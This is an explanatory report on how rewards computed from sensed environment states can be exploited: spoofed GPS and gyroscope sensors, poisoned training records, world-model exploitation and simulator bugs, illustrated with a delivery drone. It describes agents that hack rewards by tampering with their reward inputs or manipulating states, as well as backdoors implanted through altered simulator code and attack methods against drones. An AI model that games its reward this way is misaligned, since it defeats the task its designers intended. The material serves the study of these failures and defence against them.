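# How rewards based on sensed environmental state can be exploited: spoofed sensors, manipulated states, world-model errors and simulator bugs

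## What is an environment-grounded reward, and where can it be attacked?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number, called the reward, over time. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot, or a language model that writes and runs code. For language models, the reward has often come from people who read and score the agent's answers. With an environment-grounded reward, a program instead calculates the reward from measurements of the agent's environment, such as a position, a temperature or the outcome of a software test.

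Environment-grounded rewards are attractive because flattery cannot change a thermometer reading. But the measurement reaches the agent through sensors, and often through learned models and simulation software as well, and an error in any of them can produce reward for something nobody wanted. An outside attacker, meaning a person or system other than the agent, may cause the error. Or the agent's own learning or planning may find a flaw that gives reward without the intended result, which is called self-exploitation. The term does not imply intent, because a procedure that tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well will also keep the ones that score well by accident.

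### States, readings and rewards

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. The state is how the environment actually is, and how much it includes depends on the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that for a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the positions of the dirt and the furniture. For an agent acting in the wider world, it might be the state of the whole universe.

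Hardly any agent outside a board game sees the state. It receives an observation *o*, which is what the sensors report of the state. The rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes is its policy, usually a neural network. Learning consists of adjusting the policy so that it collects more reward, and "more" needs a definition when rewards arrive over many steps. The usual one is the discounted return,

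r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). That sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent: 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

Textbook treatments often write the reward as a function of the state. In practice, as Mathewson observes in *The Reward Problem*, a person most often programs a function from the agent's observations and actions to rewards. One standard exercise, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses as its example, is a simulated walking figure whose reward combines a term for staying upright, a term for moving forward and a penalty for effort. Inside a simulator the program can look up the figure's forward movement exactly, because the state is a list of numbers in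 the computer's memory. A physical robot has no such list. Something has to estimate how far it has moved, and the reward then depends on the estimate. Leaving the penalty for effort aside, there are two steps:

o = O(s), r = R(o).

The sensor O turns the state into a reading, and the reward function R turns the reading into a reward. If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same reading, R gives them the same reward, however different they are. No change to R can distinguish them if that reading is its only input. Everitt and colleagues therefore separate the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives.

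People still choose the sensor and write R, and the 2025 survey classifies hand-written formulas as "human-provided rewards". But the designers apply their judgement in advance, when they decide what will count, and nobody grades the agent's behaviour after that.

### Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards

Environment-grounded rewards are as old as reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a preprint of a book chapter, argues that AI should return to them after several years of training on human text and human ratings. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

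Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores a health agent's advice or a science agent's proposed experiment before anyone has followed the advice or run the experiment. The score therefore reflects what the expert expects to happen. They argue that this usually limits an agent's performance, because it cannot learn a strategy that its raters mark down for failing to see how good it is. To get past this limit, they propose grounded rewards, "signals that arise from the environment itself".

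In their examples, a health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor's could be the pupil's exam results. A science agent trying to reduce global warming might have a reward based on measured carbon dioxide, and an agent looking for a stronger material might have one based on tensile strength computed by a materials simulator. They also list many other candidates, including cost, error rates, profit, sales, crop yields, likes, energy consumption and speed.

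The clearest success they cite is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. This is a favourable case because a proof checker, which is a kind of sensor, checks very nearly what its users want, so its reading can differ little from the state they care about. A wristband that estimates sleep from movement can differ much more from the wearer's actual sleep, and most of the signals on the list are closer to the wristband.

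Silver and Sutton also count some human reports as grounded, such as a person saying whether a cake they ate was tasty or a patient reporting how bad a headache is. These reports describe a consequence the person has experienced, whereas an expert who scores a cake recipe without tasting the result is prejudging it. Their use of "grounded" is therefore broader than "environment-grounded" as defined above.

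Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent pursuing a single signal, such as the number of steps a user takes, does not look like a general assistant that people can steer. They propose making the reward function an adjustable neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment and outputs a single number. Given the goal "improve my fitness", it might return some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's expressed satisfaction would then guide adjustments to the network over time. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback on top and grounded signals underneath. They hope it would let people correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm, but concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would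 fail for a sufficiently capable agent.

### What grounding removes

Suppose a rater reads an answer *y* and gives it a score H(y), which is used as the reward. Correctness may raise H, but so may a confident tone, a compliment to the rater, or a falsehood that the rater has no time to check. The learning algorithm receives only the score, so it cannot distinguish these features and reinforces any that raise H.

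If the reward is instead a function of the user's resting heart rate three months later, the rater's opinion no longer appears in the formula. Persuasive writing can still raise the reward, but only by changing the heart rate, for instance by getting the user to exercise, which is roughly what the designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues generalize this reasoning. They draw the situation as a graph in which arrows stand for causal influence, and show that an agent can have influencing some quantity as an instrumental goal (a means to more reward) only if that quantity lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward. Grounding takes the rater's opinion off every such path, so flattery no longer raises the reward, however skilled the agent is at it.

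The same graph has a new node on the path, though, and that is the sensor. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, passes on a division of reward tampering into three parts from earlier work by Everitt and others:

- wireheading, in which the agent rewrites the code of its reward function;
- feedback tampering, in which it influences the people whose judgements train a reward model;
- input tampering, in which it manipulates what goes into the reward function.

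A fixed, environment-grounded reward eliminates feedback tampering. It does not prevent wireheading, since R is still a program on a computer and anyone who can edit it can change the reward without falsifying a reading. Input tampering may well become more important, because the judgement now depends entirely on the inputs.

Some of Silver and Sutton's signals protect against feedback tampering less than others. Likes, visits and sales measure people's behaviour, which an agent can influence. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotional state to generate more likes. If it is true, likes have been open to manipulation through people for years. A user's report that a cake was tasty can likewise be influenced by what the assistant said about the cake beforehand. And if a reward network learns from the user's satisfaction, an agent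 that sways the user's opinion can indirectly change its reward by changing what the network learns. A satellite receiver's readings can't be manipulated through people in this way, so it is a cleaner example.

### A delivery drone

Imagine a drone that has to carry a parcel to a goal 100 m away in a straight line. Let *p* be its true distance along that line, in metres, so that it starts at p = 0. A satellite-positioning receiver on board estimates the distance and produces a reading *o*. Once a second, a program computes the reward

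r = 1 − |100 − o| / 100.

When the receiver is accurate, the drone earns 0 at the start, 0.6 at the 60 m mark and 1 for every second it spends at the goal.

The state includes *p*, the wind, the battery charge, any walls in the way and whether the parcel is still on board. Only *p* affects the reward, and only through the receiver. The receiver calculates a position from the timing of radio signals from several satellites. The reward function converts this position into a number, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that commands that led to higher discounted returns become more likely. The policy sends a command to the motors, the drone moves, and the new state produces the next reading.

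Suppose the drone flies at 5 m/s, reaches the goal after 20 seconds and hovers there indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is about 90.1. If the receiver instead reports 100 m from the first second on while the drone sits on the launch pad, the return is 100, the highest possible. A real delivery has a lower return because the drone takes 20 seconds to reach the goal.

Finally, suppose the receiver works perfectly but the drone drops its parcel at take-off and, being lighter, flies twice as fast. It earns about 94.7, again more than the drone that delivers. With γ = 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, the returns are about 4.0 for the delivery, 5.9 for the dropped parcel and 10 for the false reading. A short horizon increases the shortcuts' relative advantage because travel time takes up more of that horizon.

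The reading goes into both the reward function and the policy, which needs the drone's position to fly it. During training, a false reading affects both. If learning stops before the drone enters service, the reward is no longer used, and a false reading can only give the finished policy the wrong position. Silver and Sutton envision agents that keep learning throughout their working lives. For a drone of that type, a false reading in service would affect what it learns as well as where it flies.

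So far the drone has learned outdoors, and few companies would accept the number of crashes this involves. Engineers have two common substitutes for the real environment. One is a world model, a learned predictor of how the environment responds to actions. To build one, they record some flights and train a network to predict the next reading and reward from the current reading and motor command. The drone can then plan by comparing the predicted results of several commands, or its policy can practise on predictions alone. The other is a simulator, in which programmers write the physics of flight, wind and collisions by hand. In both cases the computer produces the readings as well as the states, and the policy flies a real drone only afterwards.

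Silver and Sutton's scheme includes both substitutes. They suggest that a health assistant could use a world model to predict how a user's heart rate would respond to a recommendation, and they expect continued experience to correct the model's errors. Their materials agent takes its reward directly from a simulator, so a reward can be grounded in their sense without any measurement of the physical world.

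### Four routes to an unearned reward

The sensor is the most obvious place to interfere. In sensor spoofing, somebody feeds it a false signal so that the observation no longer matches the state. A transmitter near the drone's route might imitate the satellites and shift every reading forward by 40 m. The reward would then peak at p = 60, and a drone trained on it would learn to stop 40 m short. The agent can also interfere with the observations used to compute its reward, which is called reward-input tampering. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its satellite receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

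In state manipulation, someone, or the agent itself, changes the environment rather than the sensor, so that accurate readings yield reward or steer learning in an unintended way. The dropped parcel is an example of self-exploitation through state manipulation. An attacker could also place obstacles along the training course so that the drone learns to detour over a particular field, even though every position it reports is correct.

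A sensor reading can therefore be false even if the state hasn't changed, and someone can alter the state while every reading stays accurate. This matters in practice because a better receiver would defeat the transmitter but do nothing about the parcel.

The two can be hard to distinguish. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the observation still bears the intended relation to the features of the state that matter for the task. By that test, an agent that tapes a photograph over its camera is tampering with its input, even though the camera still shows exactly what is in front of it and arguably only the environment has changed. Byrnes has a similar example, a step counter attached to a paint shaker. The device correctly registers shaking, but its output is supposed to be steps, and nobody has walked. For the drone, the relevant feature is position, so metal foil over the antenna belongs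 with the spoofed sensor, even though foil is a physical object and sends no false signal.

A planner can exploit errors in a world model. Suppose the recorded flights contain few steep dives, and the network wrongly predicts that a steep dive carries the drone 30 m forward in a second. A planner that searches for the highest predicted return will pick the dive. This is called model exploitation, which means preferring a policy that looks better in the world model but is worse in the real environment. It can happen even when the receiver works perfectly and the surroundings are undisturbed, because the error is in predicting flights that have not yet happened.

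A simulator bug is an accidental flaw in hand-written training software that permits outcomes the designers meant to exclude. If the software checks for collisions only once per time step, a fast enough drone might pass through a wall between checks, and the policy could learn to fly at walls. Someone with access to the code could also change it to implant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a chosen signal, called the trigger.

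The table sets these routes against who exploits the flaw and when, with the drone as the example throughout.

| Route | Outside attacker, training | Outside attacker, deployment | Self-exploitation, training | Self-exploitation, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | False signals teach the drone to stop short | False signals lead a finished policy astray | The drone learns a manoeuvre that upsets the receiver | A drone that still learns finds such a manoeuvre in service |
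| State | Obstacles teach a detour | Someone moves the landing pad; the drone hovers over the old spot | The drone learns to drop its parcel | The drone drops customers' parcels |
| World model | Doctored flight records distort the model | Staged conditions draw the planner to where the model is wrong | The policy learns a dive that works only in the model | The planner chooses that dive over a real street |
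| Simulator | Altered code implants a backdoor | The attacker displays the trigger | The policy learns to pass through walls | The drone flies at a real wall |

Some of these cells depend on where the training took place. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can tamper with its reward only when the reward is computed in the same environment where the agent acts. A drone that trains entirely in a simulator cannot encounter a quirk of the physical receiver unless the simulated receiver reproduces it. A drone that trains outdoors can encounter the real receiver's quirks but not the simulator's bugs.

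## What does a spoofed sensor do to an agent's behaviour and learning?

Most sensors measure one thing and use it to calculate another. A satellite receiver, for example, calculates its position from radio waves. Anyone who can supply the same kind of signal can therefore change the reading without touching the device, its software or the thing it is supposed to measure.

### How sensors come to report falsehoods

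A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position by timing signals that travel more than 20,000 km and arrive so weak that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs. In jamming, the transmitter broadcasts noise and the receiver loses its position. In spoofing, the transmitter imitates the satellites with slightly wrong timing, and the receiver calculates a false position. Jamming at least gives a program that computes rewards a missing value, whereas spoofing gives it an ordinary number.

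Lidar, a laser scanner common on robots and self-driving cars, sends out pulses of light and times their echoes. Light from another source that reaches the detector at the right moment looks like an echo, so the scanner reports an object that isn't there or puts a real one at the wrong distance.

A drone's gyroscope is a chip that measures how fast the drone is turning. A microscopic structure inside the chip vibrates, and turning the chip disturbs the vibration in a measurable way. Sound or laser light can also disturb it, causing the chip to report a rotation that never happened. *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, by Han and Kim, cites several earlier experiments that produced false motion readings this way.

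Interference with satellite positioning is now routine near conflict zones. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, quotes a researcher who tracks such incidents and estimates that it affects about 900 flights a day. Pilots have heard "pull up" warnings while flying at a safe altitude and have seen their aircraft jump by miles on the cockpit map. Hunt also reports that interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February 2026, the day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran. Some of the ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. By 3 March, one shipping-data company had logged 1,735 incidents affecting 655 vessels, and the incidents typically lasted three to four hours. Shukla (2026), in *GPS Jamming Explained*, reports more than 1,650 affected vessels on 7 March.

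These counts combine jamming with spoofing, and neither airliners nor tankers learn by trial and error. The counts show that false positions are common, but not how they affect an agent that learns from them.

### The drone with a 20 m offset

The delivery drone's reward each second is 1 − |100 − o|/100, where *o* is the receiver's reading of its true distance *p* along the 100 m route. Suppose a spoofer adds 20 m to every reading during training, so that o = p + 20. The reward becomes

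r = 1 − |80 − p| / 100,

which is highest at p = 80. With γ = 0.99 and a speed of 5 m/s, a drone that stops at 80 m has a discounted return of about 93.5, and one that flies on to the real goal gets 76.9. With accurate readings the two returns would be 73.5 and 90.1. The learning algorithm will therefore favour stopping short for as long as the spoofing lasts. What the drone does afterwards depends on which sensor it steers by.

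If the receiver supplies both the reward and the policy's observations, the policy can learn the rule "go until the reading is 100". Under spoofing, this rule stops the drone at 80 m. Once the spoofing ends, the same rule takes it to 100 m, so the training has done no lasting harm.

Now suppose the policy steers using a camera pointed down at landmarks, and only the reward uses the receiver. The policy learns to stop at whatever landmark lies 80 m out. A finished policy will keep stopping there after the spoofer is switched off, because the spoofer never affected the camera. A drone that keeps learning in service could correct itself from accurate rewards, but only if it sometimes tries flying past 80 m.

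A third arrangement causes an error in the opposite direction. If a pressure plate on the landing pad supplies an accurate reward but the policy steers by the spoofed receiver, the drone learns to fly until the reading is 120. This takes it to the pad during training, but makes it overshoot by 20 m once the spoofing stops.

| What the spoofed receiver supplies in training | Learned rule | Stops at, during spoofing | Stops at, after spoofing |
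|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and reward | Go until the reading is 100 | 80 m | 100 m |
| Reward only | Go to the landmark at 80 m | 80 m | 80 m |
| Policy only | Go until the reading is 120 | 100 m | 120 m |

The recovery in the top row isn't guaranteed. If every training flight starts from the same pad with the same offset, "fly for 16 seconds and stop" earns the same reward as "fly until the reading is 100". A network that has learned to count seconds will keep stopping at 80 m.

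A spoofer can change what an agent learns without being there for every flight. Suppose it affects a fraction *q* of the camera drone's training flights, and nothing in the camera image shows which. Between 80 m and 100 m, each extra metre adds 0.01 per second to the reward on an unaffected flight and subtracts 0.01 per second on a spoofed one. The best stopping point is therefore 80 m if *q* is more than a half and 100 m if it is less. It switches abruptly because the reward formula uses an absolute value. If the reward fell with the square of the distance instead, the best stopping point would move in proportion to *q*, and spoofing a fifth of the flights would shift it by 4 m.

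Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) encountered a version of this problem in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, which tests robots in a simulated maze. The software they started from used lidar readings to detect collisions with walls, which it penalised. They wanted to add noise to the lidar, but realised this could trigger penalties for collisions that had not occurred. They therefore took collisions from the simulator's own record of physical contact, and removed a reward term based on the lidar distance to the nearest wall. This puts their lidar robot in the bottom row of the table. But their noise was random and confined to randomly placed patches of the maze, so a policy had no constant offset to learn. Training with sensor disturbances improved performance when sensors were disturbed and generally made it somewhat worse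 when they were not.

### When false rewards are too small to matter

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) uses almost the same example in its introduction, a drone whose reward depends on its satellite-measured distance from a destination. The paper's theorems concern an agent that knows its true state but receives false rewards, like the drone that steers by camera.

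They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and with a standard algorithm called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(i, a) for every state *i* and action *a*. The entry estimates the total discounted cost of taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards, and in each state the agent chooses the action with the lowest entry. If c(i, a) is the immediate cost and p(i, j, a) the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, the correct table satisfies

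Q(i, a) = c(i, a) + γ Σⱼ p(i, j, a) min_b Q(j, b).

The attacker replaces c with a false cost c̃. Huang and Zhu call the attack stealthy if the same state and action always produce the same false cost. A constant 20 m offset meets this definition, though someone checking the readings might still spot it. They prove that if the attack is consistent in this way and the false costs are bounded, the algorithm still converges to a single table, Q̃. An engineer watching the training would see normal convergence, even though the learned table is wrong.

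How wrong the answer can be follows from subtracting the two tables' equations. The largest difference between the tables is at most the largest change in cost plus γ times the largest difference between the tables. Rearranging gives

max |Q̃ − Q| ≤ max |c̃ − c| / (1 − γ).

Falsifying a cost can shift the agent's estimates by at most the size of the falsification times the effective horizon. A small falsification therefore changes the estimates only slightly, but it can still change the agent's behaviour. In each state the agent chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost, and a tiny shift can reverse the order of two nearly equal estimates.

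This leads to what Huang and Zhu call the robust region. Let D be the smallest change to the correct table, measured by the entry that changes most, that would make the attacker's preferred policy look best. If the attacker changes each cost by less than (1 − γ)D, the agent cannot learn that policy.

The paper works this out for a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and one valve. When the reservoir is full, the true cost of shutting the valve is 30, because it risks an overflow, and the true cost of opening it is −5, because it generates electricity. With γ = 0.8, the correct policy opens the valve at the high and medium levels and shuts it at the low level. The attacker wants the valve shut when the reservoir is full. The two table entries for a full reservoir are 8.71 for shutting and −26.61 for opening, a gap of about 35.3. Moving each entry by half the gap makes them equal,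 so D is 17.66, and the guaranteed safe limit is (1 − 0.8) × 17.66 = 3.532.

Changes below that limit are guaranteed to fail, but the attacker may need much larger ones to succeed. In this model a full reservoir with its valve shut stays full, so keeping it shut forever costs five times the immediate cost. To bring that total below −26.61, an attacker who falsifies only this one cost has to lower it from 30 to below about −5.3. An attacker who falsifies every cost in the most helpful direction still has to change each by about 17.7, which is five times the guaranteed limit.

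The guarantee becomes much weaker as the horizon gets longer. If the drone moves in 5 m steps and γ = 0.99, the formula guarantees that it won't learn to stop one step short only when the constant offset is below about 2.5 cm. But the drone's best stopping point doesn't change until the offset exceeds 2.5 m. A designer who relied on the formula alone would demand a far more accurate receiver than the task needs.

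Outside the robust region, an attacker who can set every cost freely can teach the agent any policy. Falsifying costs in one state can also change the agent's behaviour in another. In the reservoir, altering a cost at the medium level can make the agent open the valve at the low level and drain the water it should be saving. Finding the smallest falsification that works is difficult in practice because it requires knowing the true costs and all the transition probabilities. A constant satellite offset requires no such knowledge, but it gives the attacker little choice about what the agent learns.

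All of this applies to Q-learning with an exact, finite table. Most current agents use neural networks, and Q-learning then has no comparable guarantee of converging, even when the rewards are accurate.

### Altering the records a controller learns from

An attacker can also falsify the recorded states and leave the rewards unchanged. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (King, Do and Chen, 2023) calls this state manipulation, but this report classes it as sensor spoofing because the attack changes only the stored measurements, not the system itself.

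They study the linear-quadratic setting, one of the few control problems with an exact solution. The state *x* is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and *u* is the control, for instance a force. The setting is linear because the state changes at the rate

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where A and B are fixed matrices, and quadratic because the controller has to minimise the total cost

J = ∫₀^∞ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt.

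The matrix Q (unrelated to the table in Q-learning) penalises states far from zero, and R penalises effort. The best controller always has the form u = Kx. The algebraic Riccati equation gives the numbers in K, called gains, once A, B, Q and R are known.

King and colleagues' learner knows Q and R but not A and B. It receives a batch of recorded states, controls and costs, estimates A and B by finding the matrices that best fit the records, and then calculates K. The attacker knows this whole procedure and gets to the records first. The aim is to make the learner calculate a chosen set of gains, K†, while changing the recorded states as little as possible:

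minimise Σₖ ‖x†ₖ − xₖ‖², subject to the learner arriving at K†.

This problem is too hard to solve directly, so the attacker splits it into two steps. The attacker first looks for a false matrix Ã for which K† would be the best controller, keeping Ã as close as possible to the estimate of A that the learner would get from unaltered records. The attacker then simulates the system with Ã and the controls that were actually applied, and writes the resulting states into the records. The learner fits these records, recovers roughly Ã, and calculates roughly K†. This method keeps the change to A small, which isn't quite the same as keeping the changes to the readings small.

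One of the two simulated tests uses a car's active suspension. The attacker wants the gains that would suit a spring one-eighth as stiff as the real one.

| Gain on | Learned from honest records | Attacker's target | Learned from altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body position | −0.31 | −1.74 | −1.70 |
| Body speed | −2.57 | −2.53 | −2.62 |
| Wheel position | 30.52 | 32.10 | 30.80 |
| Wheel speed | 2.21 | 2.26 | 2.25 |

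King and colleagues count this as a success with small errors. The gain on body position moved almost all the way to its target, but the gain on wheel position moved less than a fifth of the way. The altered suspension takes slightly longer to settle after a bump, which would make the ride less comfortable. In the other test, on a system with randomly chosen numbers, the gains came much closer to their targets, and the resulting controller took far longer to bring the system to rest.

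They don't report how much the recorded states changed in total, but the matrices they print give some idea. In the random system, the difference between the false and honest matrices is about twice as large as the honest matrix itself (measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is hardly minimal in the everyday sense. In the suspension, by contrast, no entry changed by more than 0.16, in a matrix whose largest entry is over 3,400.

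Even the suspension attack uses a false matrix that is physically impossible, because it implies that the wheel's position changes 1.06 times as fast as the wheel's recorded speed. A program that compared the two columns could find the discrepancy. King and colleagues did not test any detector and leave detection to future work.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) describes an earlier attack on the same kind of learner, which changed the recorded rewards but not the states. In simulation, the altered rewards taught a vehicle to drive to a destination the attacker chose. Recorded rewards therefore need protection as well as recorded states. The paper also notes that changing only a few records can be easier to carry out and harder to detect.

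### The worst possible reading after training

A false sensor reading can lead a trained policy to take a wrong action even after it has stopped learning. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examines how severe the consequences can be, and gives the example of a car that plans its route from an inaccurate GPS position and drives into a wall.

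They define a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each true state *s* there is a set B(s) of readings that the adversary may substitute, for example all positions within 10 m of the real one. The agent chooses its action from the false reading ŝ, while the environment responds from the true state *s*. For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the most damaging adversary satisfies

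V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The false reading enters only through π, and everything else depends on the true state. Ordinary sensor noise would replace the minimum with an average, which is usually much less harmful to the agent.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best in every state and never needs to act at random, but these guarantees can fail when an adversary alters the agent's sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the adversary swaps the readings so that the normally optimal policy always chooses wrongly and earns nothing, while choosing actions at random earns something. They also prove that, among policies that react only to the current reading, there may be none that is best in every state, because protecting the agent in one state can leave it more exposed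 in another.

They do find a limit on the damage. If a permitted false reading never changes the policy's action probabilities by more than *d*, the adversary can reduce the value of any state by at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · d,

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. For γ = 0.99 the factor in front of R_max · d is about 19,800. No adversary could ever reduce the return by more than 200 R_max anyway, so the limit is informative only when *d* is below about 1%. It has still been useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for policies whose actions change sharply when the reading changes slightly.

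In their experiments, disturbances chosen by an adversary did much more harm than random ones. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a standard policy earned 3,168 on average without interference. Random disturbances up to a fixed size reduced this to 2,915, while the worst disturbances they could find within the same limit reduced it to 734. A policy trained with the penalty earned 3,523 undisturbed and 1,403 under the strongest attack. In the video game Pong, changing the brightness of each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range turned a perfect score of 21 into −21, the lowest possible. With the penalty, the policy still scored 21 under attack. Training under attack, a more obvious defence, did badly in Hopper, where the resulting policy earned 174 even without interference.

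In these experiments the adversary could examine the policy's neural network and adjust every number it received at every step. A radio transmitter beside a flight path can't do that, but it can shift the reported position, which is one of many inputs. The results are best read as an upper range for the harm, and they don't show how close a physically plausible attack can get.

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) tests a drone with a learned navigation policy. False GPS positions reversed the drone's path and caused a collision, but again the attacker could choose any input.

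### Steering a drone through its gyroscope

Han and Kim's experiment puts tighter limits on the attacker and reports success rates. It targets PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots. Both autopilots use hand-designed controllers, so only the attacker has a learned policy.

The attack works because the autopilot uses each gyroscope reading almost immediately to keep the drone steady, while its software for estimating sensor errors depends on satellite fixes, which arrive much less often. No other sensor on the drone measures rotation directly, so the software can detect a false rotation only after it has made the drone drift. If the gyroscope falsely reports a slow roll to the right, the controller rolls the drone to the left until the reading returns to zero. The drone then keeps tilting to the left while the gyroscope shows no rotation.

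In preliminary simulations, a constant false rotation reading carried a hovering drone about 400 m away on average before the software compensated. A false accelerometer reading with the same initial effect moved it only 2.2 m, because satellite data reveal errors in acceleration almost at once.

A constant error eventually stops working, so Han and Kim trained an attack policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Once a second, the policy observes the drone's motion from outside, without access to the autopilot's internal estimates, and chooses the next false rotation. It steered the drone from 220 m away into a target area of 10 m radius in 85.1% of 1,200 simulated flights. A simpler method, which recalculated the direction of the error every second from the drone's position, succeeded in 20.8% of its 24 trials. A version of the policy adapted to use onboard sensor data succeeded in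 all seven outdoor flights with real drones, which started about 52 m from the target in winds gusting to 7.9 m/s.

In the outdoor flights, the researchers sent the false rotations to the drone as software messages, not through sound or light. They describe the results as an upper bound on what an attacker able to falsify the rotations could achieve. The flights show that false rotations can steer the drone, but they did not test whether physical interference could produce those rotations.

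### Would anyone notice?

Crude spoofing is often easy to detect. A crew whose instruments place the ship at an airport, as happened near Iran in February 2026, can see that something is wrong. Han and Kim dismiss ordinary satellite spoofing as "trivially detectable" by modern drones, which compare satellite positions with readings from their motion sensors.

Detecting spoofing helps a learning agent a good deal. If a training program discards every reward from a suspect flight, the attacker can still slow learning but can no longer direct it. Detection helps a vehicle already under way less, because knowing that a position is false doesn't reveal the true one. During the Gulf interference, some tankers turned back. Frequent alarms also lose their effect. The president of an international pilots' federation told Hunt that false warnings were becoming normal, and feared that pilots might stop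 trusting the systems that issue them.

Attackers can also stay below the level that sets off an alarm. A spoofer who adds 2 m instead of 20 m makes the camera drone stop 2 m short, which might be harmless over a field but not over a narrow landing pad. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) describes the same tactic against drones that use learned policies to avoid obstacles, where attackers prefer subtle falsification because it avoids the navigation system's integrity checks. The drone may still complete its mission, so the success rate misses much of the effect. The paper instead measures the gap between how close the drone appears to come to an obstacle and how close it really comes.

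Han and Kim give the clearest evidence on detection. They kept their false rotations well under half the level at which PX4 declares a gyroscope faulty, and never triggered that alarm. Other safety responses started in about a fifth of the simulated attacks, when the drone detected an implausible position, but they switched off after about two seconds on average and the attack continued. A separate detector, which checks whether the drone's movements match its commands, flagged 5 of the 21 successful attacks tested against it (23.8%). The sample is small and the test used an old version of ArduPilot, so the true rate could be quite different.

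Extra sensors would make some of these attacks easier to catch, but a careful enough attacker may leave no inconsistency to find. Raising an alarm only for large errors is a weak defence. When Han and Kim fed the drone random false rotations within the same size limit, it never reached the target area in 24 attempts, so the attack's success came from the choice and timing of the errors.

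## When can extra sensors or checks recover the true reward?

Suppose the delivery drone is hovering 80 m along its 100 m route and has five position sensors, two of which a spoofer controls. The sensors report 79, 80, 81, 100 and 100. Their average is 88, and the spoofer could move the average anywhere by making one false reading large enough. Their median, the middle value in order of size, is 81. A reward program that used the median would give a reward of 0.81 instead of the true 0.80. Two false readings can't distort the reward much more than this, because when three of the five readings are unspoofed, the median always lies between the lowest and highest of those three.

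If the spoofer takes over a third sensor, the readings might be 79, 80, 100, 100 and 100. The median is now 100, so the drone earns the full reward while it is still 20 m short of the goal. A different formula wouldn't help, because the same five readings could appear if the drone really were at 100 m and somebody had falsified the two low ones.

### Sensors that measure different quantities

A drone is more likely to carry a mixture of sensors, some for position and others for speed. The number of false sensors such a mixture can tolerate follows from a result by Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. They describe a linear system with N sensors by

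x(t+1) = Ax(t),  y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).

As in the car suspension example, the matrix A determines how the state *x*, a list of *n* numbers, changes. C determines what each sensor would report without an attack. The attacker adds *e* to these readings, which can be arbitrarily large but is zero for every sensor outside the attacker's control. The task is to calculate the starting state from several rounds of readings, knowing that at most *q* sensors give false readings but not which ones. A then gives every later state.

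Let *z* be the difference between two possible starting states. A sensor responds to *z* if its honest readings would differ between the two cases at some step, that is, if its entry in CAᵗz is not zero for some *t*. Fawzi and colleagues prove that recovery is possible exactly when, for every *z* other than zero,

number of sensors that respond to z > 2q.

To see why, suppose only 2*q* sensors respond to the difference between states *a* and *b*. If the true state is *a*, the attacker can make *q* of those sensors report what they would under *b*. If the true state is *b*, the attacker can make the other *q* report what they would under *a*, which produces the same readings. With one more responding sensor, at least one honest sensor always contradicts the wrong state. Since there are only N sensors, *q* must be less than half of N.

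They also prove that systems with randomly chosen matrices almost always reach this limit within *n* rounds. Engineered systems often fall short of it because many entries in their matrices are exactly zero. For example, suppose the drone has three position sensors and two speed sensors, and coasts at constant speed. The speed sensors can't distinguish two starting states that differ only in position. That leaves three sensors that can, so the drone can tolerate one false sensor, even though it carries five.

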